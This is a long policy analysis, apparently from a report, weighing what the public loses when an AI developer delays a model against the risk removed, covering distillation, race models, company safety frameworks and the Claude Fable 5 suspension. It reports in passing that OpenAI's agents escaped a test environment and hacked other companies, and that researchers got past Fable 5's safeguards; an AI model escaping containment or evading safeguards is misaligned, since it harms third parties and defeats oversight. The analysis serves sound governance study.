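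In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also believed that "tool AI" could supply most of what people want from the technology. Tool AI has only one or two of three properties: high intelligence, generality and autonomy. This makes it easier to control than systems with all three, which Aguirre saw as the main danger. The essay therefore proposed limits on computing power and strict legal liability for systems that combine all three.

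The hurricane model fits this case well because it is extremely good at its task, cheap to run and unable to do anything else. Protein design fits less well. The services Drexler described were all available as open-source software, but in Anthropic's experiment a general model chose among them and combined them. Drexler could answer that coordination is one more service. But in practice, a system that can read the research on an unfamiliar protein, install ten programs and recover from their errors already has much of the generality that the proposal was meant to avoid.

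The main argument against relying on specialised tools is that generality is itself the benefit. A specialised tool needs training data and enough users to pay for its development. Google DeepMind had records of nearly 5,000 storms for its storm-forecasting model, and storms affect millions of people. Nobody will build a tool to reconcile one small charity's three incompatible membership lists, but a general model can reconcile them in an afternoon. Each job of this kind is worth little, but together they may account for much of what people get from AI.

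This reply is a good argument for having some general model, but a weaker one for releasing a particular model on time, because the charity could use last year's model or a rival's. It is therefore a stronger objection to Aguirre's limits, which would apply to every developer, than to a safeguard at one company.

The number of specialised tools can also overstate their help, because they reduce the loss only in jobs that the new model does better than the old one. In the worked example of a six-month delay, users lost 12.8 units. If specialised tools matched the new model in jobs that made up 30 per cent of that loss, the loss would fall to about 9 units. If they were good only at jobs that the older model already did perfectly well, the loss would stay at 12.8. A developer or regulator should therefore list what the new model does better before looking for tools that do the same jobs.

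The table applies this to one developer holding back a general model in late 2026.

| Kind of benefit | Available substitute | What is still lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecasts | Google DeepMind's published model | Nothing in the forecast; perhaps some help with writing warnings |
| Predicting a protein's shape | AlphaFold and similar tools | Very little |
| Designing binders, for experts | RFdiffusion and newer open-source tools | Time, and control in ordinary language |
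| Designing binders, for non-experts | The same tools, run by an older or rival general model | Perhaps 15 per cent of successful designs, on one uncertain comparison |
| Whole software projects | Older or rival general models | Little on routine work, more on long or hard projects |
| Office work across several programs | Older or rival general models | Speed, and some tasks the older model fails |
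| New mathematical proofs | Rival general models, with Lean for checking | Results that no rival attempts |
| Rare, one-off jobs | Older or rival general models | Only the jobs that those models cannot do |

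## Whether the substitutes would still arrive

When a developer holds back a general model, most of its users would use an older model or a rival's instead. The worked example of a six-month delay assumes that the rival releases its model on a fixed date whatever the developer does. But AI companies learn from each other's releases and react to each other's plans, and a government can restrict several of them at once. If the rival's model is delayed for any of these reasons, the public loses more than the 12.8 units calculated earlier.

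### Learning from the leader

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model thousands of questions and trains its own model to imitate the best answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. Distillation can't transfer everything the stronger model can do, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

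On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies date the practice to late 2024 and name the American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competing models.

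Three of the six companies made open-weight models that substitute for the leading closed ones: DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If much of those models' quality comes from distillation, a developer that withholds its model also holds back some of the alternatives its users would turn to.

People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, called it "part of the reason" in remarks quoted by Just Security. These are opinions rather than measurements, and the US and Chinese governments both have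 an interest in the answer.

The worked example shows how large the dependence would have to be to change a decision. Let q be the share of the rival's improvement over the older model that depends on learning from the new one. The rival's improvement saves users 11.2 units in all (24 minus 12.8), so if the rival can't learn from an unreleased model, the forgone benefit is

F = 12.8 + 11.2 × q

The loss is 12.8 when q is zero, as before, and 24 when q is 1, as if there were no rival. It passes the limit of 20 when q is about 0.64. The developer could therefore refuse the delay if "the main reason" means two-thirds of the improvement, but probably couldn't if distillation is one factor among four or five.

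However, q is probably smaller than the share of past progress that distillation explains, because withholding one model removes only one source of answers. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan published work that used GPT-4o, six months after OpenAI had replaced it as ChatGPT's standard model. Google has also found attempts to extract its Gemini models' abilities, so a company that can't query Anthropic's newest model can query others.

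A company needs time to collect a new model's answers and train on them, so a rival that matches the model within a month or two probably started work before the release. For the leading American developers, whose lags are mostly that short, q may be close to zero. q is more likely to be large for open-weight models, which take longer to catch up.

Rivals can also copy a method once they know it works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1 and showed that training a model to reason at length before answering improved its answers. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, the following January. Other companies were already experimenting with the idea, so it is hard to say how much o1 sped up R1. A White House official also said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which makes it difficult to separate what DeepSeek gained by copying the method from what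 it gained by training on the models' outputs.

Other developers may need little more than the news that a method works to copy it. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it announced what the model could do, so other companies learned that those capabilities were achievable even though they couldn't query the model. A developer that kept its model secret would slow its rivals more and increase the public's loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

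### Rivals that slow down or speed up

A rival may change its plans because the leader has held back. It might slow down because it faces less competition, or speed up by using the leader's former customers, staff and chips.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of a race between AI teams. Teams differ in skill, and each decides how much caution to sacrifice for speed. The team with the highest score for skill minus caution wins, and a careless winner may cause a disaster. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely, and so can telling the teams how far the others have got. By that logic, a developer that drops out lets the others take more care, so their models might arrive later. But a developer that delays a finished model hasn't dropped out, and the paper's model can't show how the others would react to the delay, because each team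 decides only once.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three companies that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The first to arrive is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three. In Gan's main scenario, each company spends 50 per cent of its computing power on this research and takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If one company cuts its share to almost nothing, the other two each cut theirs to 35 per cent.

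Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that cutting the research share by almost a third would delay the two rivals by only 11 per cent, from 18 months to about 20, because computing power keeps growing. If the rival in the worked example slowed in the same proportion, it would match the delayed model about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and the forgone benefit would rise from 12.8 to about 13.7. Delaying one finished model would presumably provoke a smaller response than nearly stopping research.

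In this model, rivals can also speed up. When one of the three companies slows a little, the others have more reason to go faster because a month's lead improves their odds of winning by more. But each of them also expects to win more, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. This second effect is stronger, and the others slow down, if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would keep without winning. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so a slight slowdown by one company has no effect on the others, while a drastic one makes them slow down. With only two companies, the rival always slows down.

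*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two companies that can change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the best AI is ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady pace. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, the leader races to a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then waits, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up with the leader. Both then wait if they aren't too far ahead of safety research.

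The leader's pause therefore doesn't slow the follower's attempt to catch up. The worked example stops counting the rival's improvements once its model is as good as the delayed one, so the forgone benefit would still be 12.8 if the rival stopped improving at that point. Stopping there would affect later models.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants, playing in pairs, chose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that raised their own risk of a setback. Other things being equal, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one. Players tended to take more risks when they were behind and fewer when they were ahead. A company that sees the leader hold back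 might therefore slow down too, especially once it has overtaken the leader.

This is weak evidence about companies. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only some versions. Each player's risk also fell only on that player, whereas a serious AI disaster would harm everyone.

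Both economic models also leave out the resources rivals could gain from a competitor's delay. In Gan's model, each company has its own supply of computing power, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, companies pay nothing for development. In the worked example, the rival gains 8 units of profit from customers who switch, and could spend it on chips and researchers. A developer that delays a finished model frees few chips, because its customers still use the older model. If it stops training new models altogether, it may free more chips and lose staff who want to work on new models. The economic models may therefore overstate how much rivals would slow down.

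### The argument over pausing alone

AI companies debated how rivals would respond to a pause for much of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, predicted that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint one. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In a report the same week, OpenAI argued that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

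In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. They said competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Yet Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its model training that month, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Competition evidently doesn't rule out every pause, at least when a company has just had a serious failure.

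*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps in September. Anthropic would give independent evaluators access to its offices and systems without waiting for anyone else. Limiting the speed of progress would require coordination, first among companies in democracies and then worldwide. The chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. The Trump administration objected that China would not pause, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

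How much the public loses depends on how rivals respond. If Anthropic is right that a lone pause would mainly put another company in front, its users would lose fairly little, because that company would sell them a comparable model. Supporters of a lone pause hope that it would shame other companies into following and push governments to act. The second effect has some precedent, since Axios credits Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos Preview's capabilities with jolting the US government into the role of gatekeeper. But if a lone pause did lead everyone to stop, the substitutes would disappear and the loss in the worked example would approach 24. A developer can't promise that the whole industry will follow its example and also assume that its users can all switch to rivals' new models.

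### When one restriction covers several models

In June 2026, US restrictions covered a leading model and its closest new substitute at the same time. On 26 June, while Claude Fable 5 was still suspended, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 but limited it to around 20 approved companies at the government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

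For five days, until Fable 5 returned on 1 July, most people could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. According to Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way*, published test results suggested that GPT-5.6 could compete with every model except Fable 5, and that its strongest version might match Fable 5 too. A programmer who had lost Fable 5 would have been a natural customer for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's complaint that the government's process "keeps the best tools from users" was stronger before 1 July than after it, when people waiting for GPT-5.6 could use Fable 5 instead.

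The overlap arose because officials were worried about both models' abilities in computer security. A rule based on what models can do is likely to cover the best substitutes first, because a rival's model is a good substitute only if it can do roughly what the withheld model does. When such a rule applies, R in the formula should be the value of the best model still available. In late June, that was an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, or an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2.

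If a safeguard delays a release because one developer's training went wrong, the government has no reason to restrict its rivals, so the original timetable for their models is more believable.

Safeguards that begin at one or two companies can also spread. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a US agency test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) describes a presidential order in June that set up a voluntary system under which the government can see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to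 check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results.

Amodei describes another way that safeguards spread. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but if he is right, a successful safeguard will gradually remove the substitutes that kept the loss of benefit small when it was first adopted.

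### When every developer adopts the safeguard

Suppose every developer adopts the six-month delay. Users of the delayed model can then switch only to an older model, so they lose 4 units a month, and the forgone benefit rises from 12.8 back to 24. The limit also rises from 20, because the rival's model is delayed too. If each delay removes risk worth 2 units, the two together remove 4, and multiplying by a disproportion factor of 10 gives a joint limit of 40.

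The figure of 24 units excludes people who would have used the rival's new model anyway. Suppose there are as many of them as people already counted, none can switch to the developer's model, and their older model is also worth 6 units a month. Because of the delay, they lose 2 units a month in months 2 to 4 and 4 units a month in the last two months, or 14 units in total.

| Who delays | Loss to the developer's users | Loss to the rival's own customers | Total |
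|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 12.8 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Rival only | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Both | 24 | 14 | 38 |

The joint loss of 38 is just under the limit of 40, so both companies must accept the delay. But if each delay removes only 1.5 units of risk, the limit for one company is 15. The developer assumes that its rival will release on time, calculates a loss of 12.8 and must accept the delay. The rival makes the same assumption about the developer, calculates a loss of 14 and must also accept. Together they lose 38 units of benefit to remove 3 units of risk. That exceeds the joint limit of 30, so the two delays are grossly disproportionate together, even though each is required when assessed alone.

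If the companies decide in turn, the answer depends on who goes first. When each delay removes 2 units of risk, the first company must accept a delay, because the loss of 12.8 or 14 units is below the threshold of 20. The second company's delay would remove the last good substitute, adding 24 units to the loss if that company is the developer and 25.2 if it is the rival. Both figures are above 20, so the second company may refuse.

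The combined loss from several developers delaying models at once is easiest to overlook when a regulator makes a common safeguard recognised good practice, after which a developer can no longer refuse it on grounds of cost. Five developers might each adopt a six-month testing period, assuming that the other four would keep releasing models. A regulator could see all five doing it and make the period standard, although nobody had calculated the combined loss from all five delays. That calculation should come before the safeguard becomes standard.

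A rule for everyone can also last much longer than one company's delay. If a government review added a month to every release, people would always be a month behind the models they could otherwise have had. If better models caused all of the rise in valuations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, each month of progress is worth about $3.30 a month per user. Across 115 million US users, staying one month behind would cost about $380m a month, or $4.6bn a year. With a factor of 10, the review would be compulsory only if it removed risk worth at least $460m a year.

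That estimate also assumes that the review adds a month to the schedule, but a developer could shorten the delay by submitting its model while still running its own tests.

If companies slow their research as well as their releases, they can use the freed computing power to serve customers, who might then get faster or cheaper access to existing AI models. In Gan's model, companies start with 45 per cent of their computing power serving customers and 50 per cent improving their AI models. When a common rule cuts the research share almost to zero, the share serving customers can more than double. Gan cautions that the model leaves out prices and customer demand, so it can't show whether customers would be better off overall.

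Companies that agreed on a delay might also face questions under competition law, which deals with what customers lose when competitors act together. Gan notes that the US Department of Justice judges some joint work on standards case by case, and that an agreement about safety standards or the pace of research differs from one about prices or output. A joint delay in releasing finished models looks closer to an agreement on output, so the companies would probably want the government's approval first.

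### Parfit's objection to counting each effect alone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit explained the problem with assessing each act separately. In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, because the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself.

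If two developers have equally good models ready on the same day and users can switch freely, each developer can truthfully say that users would lose nothing if it alone withheld its model. But if both withhold their models for six months, users lose 24 units, even though the two separate estimates add up to zero.

Parfit held responsible only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. A third company whose new model was no better than the old ones would therefore share no responsibility for the 24 units, since releasing the model would have helped nobody.

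Parfit didn't think people should ignore what others will do, however. In another of his examples, 100 miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. One of the four could leave and save ten other people alone, and a fifth person would take the empty place. Parfit concluded from this replaceability that the rescuer should leave, because 110 people would then survive instead of 100. By the same reasoning, a developer that delays alone is right to count the loss as 12.8 units. It should consider the joint loss if others are delaying too, or would do so because of its example.

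### Sharing the loss with Shapley values

When several companies cause a loss together, a regulator may want to know how much of it to attribute to each, for instance to divide the cost of compensating users. A method published by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953 averages how much each participant adds across every order in which they could act. For the two developers with equal models, the first to withhold adds nothing to the loss and the second adds 24. Each developer is first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 12.

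The same method works when the companies differ. Using the losses in the table above:

Developer: (12.8 + 24) ÷ 2 = 18.4

Rival: (14 + 25.2) ÷ 2 = 19.6

The shares add up to the joint loss of 38. If each delay removes 2 units of risk, both shares are below the individual limit of 20, and both companies must accept. If each delay removes 1.5 units, both shares are above the limit, which is then 15, and both companies may refuse. In these two cases the shares give the same decision as the joint assessment, and it no longer matters which company goes first.

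Gan also averages over the orders in which causes can be removed, to explain why companies race. They are in a contest for the prize, and each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 per cent. The average, 65 per cent, is the contest's Shapley value.

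The method requires an estimate of the loss for every combination of companies that might delay. With two companies, there are four combinations, counting the one in which neither delays. With five, there are 32. Each combination would need its own forecast of what people could still use.

A Shapley value is also a poor guide for a company that already knows what the others will do. In the mine, any four of the five people can raise the lift, so each has a Shapley value of 20 lives. A rescuer who compared that with the ten lives elsewhere would stay on the platform, and ten people would die unnecessarily. The developer's share of 18.4 units could mislead it in the same way. If its rival is certain to release on time, the public loses 12.8 units from the delay.

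## Applying the same reasoning to risk

In the worked example of a six-month delay, rivals replaced most of the withheld model's benefit, but the value of the risk reduction stayed at 2 units. A rival's model that helps programmers as much as the withheld one may also help attackers as much. Some of the harm would then happen anyway, and the delay would reduce risk by less than the developer's safety staff expect. This is the main objection to defending a safeguard by pointing to substitutes, and it can reverse the calculation's result.

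### One baseline for both sides

A developer can measure the benefit of its model against a world with no other AI, or against a world where people can already use rivals' models. It has to measure the risk against the same baseline.

Suppose rivals' models would cause half of the harm anyway. The table shows the ratio of the sacrifice to the risk reduction for each combination of baselines. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer may refuse the delay if this ratio is more than 10.

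| Baseline for the risk | Benefit compared with no AI (60 units) | Benefit compared with what people would still have (12.8 units) |
|---|---|---|
| No other AI (risk reduction of 2 units) | 30 | 6.4 |
| Rivals' models available (risk reduction of 1 unit) | 60 | 12.8 |

The original calculation gave 6.4, so the developer had to accept the delay. That calculation subtracted what rivals would supply from the benefit but not from the risk, so it favored the safeguard too much if half the harm would happen anyway. In that case, subtracting the rivals' share from both gives the correct result, 12.8, and the developer may refuse the delay. Subtracting it only from the risk is the opposite mistake and gives 60. Subtracting it from neither gives 30, which is consistent but assumes there are no rivals.

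More generally, let s be the share of the benefit that people would get anyway and r the share of the harm that would happen anyway. (In the earlier formula, s was the share of users who can switch.) Then

true ratio = claimed ratio × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − r)

In the example s is about 79 per cent. If r were also 79 per cent, the two adjustments would cancel out and the ratio would still be 30. Replaceability lowers the ratio, and so favours the safeguard, only if s is larger than r. When r is 50 per cent, the ratio falls only to 12.8, which is still above 10.

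The limit on the sacrifice is 20 × (1 − r), which equals 12.8 units when r is 36 per cent. The developer must accept the delay if r is below 36 per cent and may refuse if it is above. If users take weeks to switch, the forgone benefit is 15.9 units and this threshold falls to about 20 per cent.

The developer bears the burden of proving that r is high enough. If it thinks r is equally likely to be zero or 50 per cent, it should use the average, 25 per cent, and accept the delay. Even at 50 per cent, the loss exceeds the limit by only 28 per cent. HSE would not call that compelling when the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three. The loss reaches three times the limit only when r is about 79 per cent.

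A delay also has to prevent harm, not just postpone it. If the developer releases the same model with the same protections in month 7, an attacker who waits can do the same harm. The delay removes risk only if someone uses the six months well, for example by building better filters or fixing flaws in software before attackers find them.

### How much of the harm would happen anyway

The answer depends on the kind of harm. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between deliberate misuse, accidents and AI systems that escape human control.

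Someone planning a cyberattack needs only one unguarded model and doesn't need a purchasing department's approval to use it, so attackers may switch more easily than the hospitals and small businesses that miss out on the benefit. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards, r for misuse could be close to 100 per cent while s is much lower.

If the rival's safeguards are strong, however, its model can replace much of the lost benefit while allowing little of the prevented misuse. The public version of GPT-5.5, which had strict limits on security work, was such a substitute. The case for a safeguard is strongest when substitutes like this exist.

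Open-weight models are more likely to replace the harm, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. Suppose misuse would do the same harm in each month of the six-month delay, and attackers could switch as soon as an open-weight model caught up. If it caught up after four months, it would replace the harm in the last two, and r would be 33 per cent. If it caught up after three months, r would be 50 per cent.

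The developer could therefore refuse the delay if open-weight models were less than about 3.8 months behind. Measured lags for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 range from 3.4 months to almost 7, so some are below that figure and some are above it.

These figures assume that attackers always switch to the model that helps them most, which Williams and colleagues doubt. Attackers might not know which model is the most dangerous, and might use a famous one that helps them less. Running an open-weight model also takes hardware and skill. When a company matches a rival's weaker safeguards, misuse risk stays the same only if attackers also gain nothing from combining the two models, which the brief describes as unlikely.

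Combining models can make r negative. Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of success with either of two models alone, but a 5 per cent chance with both, because each is good at a step the other does badly. If one is already on sale, withholding the other cuts the chance from 5 per cent to 2. This reduction of 3 percentage points is larger than the 2 per cent chance the withheld model would give the attacker by itself. Here r is minus 50 per cent, because the rival's model makes the safeguard more valuable.

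Accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice or encouraging a suicide, increase with the number of people exposed. If a developer adds a filter against such responses and its users stay with the developer, the filter protects all of them however dangerous the rival's model is, so r is close to zero. Williams and colleagues make the converse point that if a company removes a protection because a rival lacks it, the company's users are exposed to the danger as well as the rival's.

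Unlike a filter, a delay sends users to the rival. In the example, 80 per cent of users have the rival's model for five of the six months, which is two-thirds of the total exposure. Assuming the older model causes no accidents, r is 67 per cent if the rival's model causes as many accidents per user as the withheld one would have, 33 per cent if it causes half as many, and 133 per cent if it causes twice as many. In the last case, the delay increases the number of accidents.

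Loss of control behaves differently again. If two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent

If two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 1.99 per cent. Withholding one model lowers the risk to 1 per cent. This reduction is 0.99 percentage points instead of a full point because, in 1 per cent of the cases where the withheld model would have caused a catastrophe, the other model would have caused it anyway. So r is only 1 per cent. It would take 45 other models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance, to raise r above 36 per cent.

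By the same arithmetic, pessimism about other companies weakens the case for any one developer to delay. Someone who thinks those companies have a 50 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe has to set r at 50 per cent.

The chances may not be independent, either. Companies train their models in similar ways, so one mistaken method could make all the models fail in the same circumstances. If two models either both escape or both stay under control, withholding one would change nothing and r would be 100 per cent. But Williams and colleagues warn that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which would make two escapes more than twice as bad as one.

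The table applies these shares to the example, where the forgone benefit is 12.8 units.

| Kind of harm | Assumption about other models | r | Limit on the sacrifice | Must the developer accept the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An open-weight model catches up after 4 months | 33% | 13.3 | Yes, narrowly |
| Misuse | An open-weight model catches up after 3 months | 50% | 10 | No |
| Accidents | The rival's model causes half as many per user | 33% | 13.3 | Yes, narrowly |
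| Accidents | The rival's model causes as many per user | 67% | 6.7 | No |
| Loss of control | One other model, with an independent 1% chance | 1% | 19.8 | Yes |
| Loss of control | All models share the same flaw | 100% | 0 | No |

Most models pose several of these dangers, so r is an average weighted by the value of each. Suppose misuse accounts for 1 of the 2 units, and accidents and loss of control for half a unit each. If r is 50 per cent for misuse, 67 per cent for accidents and 1 per cent for loss of control, the average is 42 per cent and the developer may refuse the delay. It might still have to adopt a safeguard aimed only at loss of control, since rivals would replace so little of that harm.

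### What the companies' frameworks say

AI companies already apply this reasoning when they assess a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. The baseline might be a human expert, the AI of an earlier year, the company's own last model or a competitor's model. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. Two of the six have since revised or begun revising their frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a December 2025 survey, still listed the other four companies' frameworks.

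| Company | How the framework treats other developers' models | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May argue that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, with extra approval if the argument is important to a decision | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | May relax a safeguard if a rival releases a dangerous model without a comparable one | April 2025, still in use in September 2026 |
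| Google DeepMind | May adjust its security if public models with weaker security have similar abilities | September 2025 |
| Meta | Treats a risk as critical only if the harm would not happen without its particular model | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools | February 2025 |

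Meta's definition is all or nothing. If Meta and a rival each had a model that could enable the same attack, neither model would be critical, because the attack could still happen if one of them were withheld. Parfit's example of two shooters has the same problem. Neither shooter makes a difference, because the victim would have died even if one of them had not fired.

OpenAI attaches the most conditions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it commits to confirming rigorously that a rival has released such a model, announcing any change to its own safeguards, judging that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and staying more protective than the rival. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, applied the same framework to the company's new model, although Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after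 the Hugging Face breach*, that a revision was under way.

Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Its old policy started with strict safeguards and let the company lower them if another developer reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, but kept all its existing safeguards.

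Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for using the marginal argument. If Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors' and say how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

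The policy also calls for an account of the benefits of going ahead, but it sets no baseline for them. Anthropic could fully comply while subtracting the harm that rivals would cause anyway and counting all the benefits that rivals would supply anyway. That combination gave a ratio of 60.

One of Anthropic's commitments is stricter than the gross disproportion test. It applies to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay as long as necessary to show that it has contained catastrophic risk. Then r is close to zero, so a delay removes the most risk, but s is also low. In the example, users with no rival to turn to would lose 24 units against a limit of 20, so the developer could refuse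 to delay under the test. But a model that could replace a research staff would presumably carry much more than 2 units of risk, which would raise the limit.

### How comparing with competitors can weaken safeguards

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons accurately. A company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed one of the company's thresholds. It would know even less about a competitor's model, and competitors keep some of their safeguards secret. Commercial pressure also gives a company a reason to believe its rivals are careless.

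Even accurate comparisons could start what the brief calls a race to the bottom. If each company is allowed to match the weakest safeguards in the industry, the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far safeguards can drop, since two companies that both kept the promise could not take turns undercutting each other. However, both could lower their safeguards to just above those of a reckless third company.

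The other concern in the brief is gradual erosion. Suppose ten decisions in a row each increase the total risk by 5 per cent, and each company treats the risk it finds as the new baseline. Every increase looks small, but together they raise the total by 63 per cent.

A fixed baseline would show the whole increase, and some frameworks already use one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's rule for biological and chemical weapons, which measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's equivalent compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023.

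A fixed baseline is a poor guide to one company's delay, however, because it leaves out the alternatives attackers and users have today. A developer needs the current baseline to calculate what its own delay would change, and a fixed one to calculate how much danger it and its competitors have jointly added. That joint danger can be high even if a delay by any one company would barely change it.

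### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 led to a public dispute over how unusual the model's dangerous abilities were. The US government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic then tested whether other models could produce the same results. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws, and in the one case where Fable 5 had done more than find a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

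If Anthropic was right, r was about 100 per cent for this behaviour and the suspension removed almost none of that risk. But s was also high, at least for programmers, who Hua found mostly went back to Opus 4.8 and finished work at about the same rate. When both shares are close to 100 per cent, a very small difference between them changes the result a lot. If s is 95 per cent and r is 99, the true ratio is five times the claimed one, and if the figures are swapped, it is a fifth. Nobody could have measured either share that precisely in June.

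Anthropic's tests also covered only what the Amazon researchers had shown. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If someone had extended the method to reach those abilities, they could not have done the same harm with another company's model. So r could be about 100 per cent for the reported behaviour and close to zero for an extension of the method.

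Anthropic said the reported method exposed none of the model's unique abilities, and that by 30 June nobody had found a way to unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The case for the suspension therefore depends on the chance that someone would have found one. That chance may have been small, but it is no smaller because other models can do the easier work.

Anthropic's response had a similar difficulty. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so the filter can do little to reduce that danger unless Opus 4.8 has safeguards against it. The filter is probably most useful for preventing people from building on the method. Users also lose little when it blocks a request, because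 they still get an answer from a model that is nearly as good.

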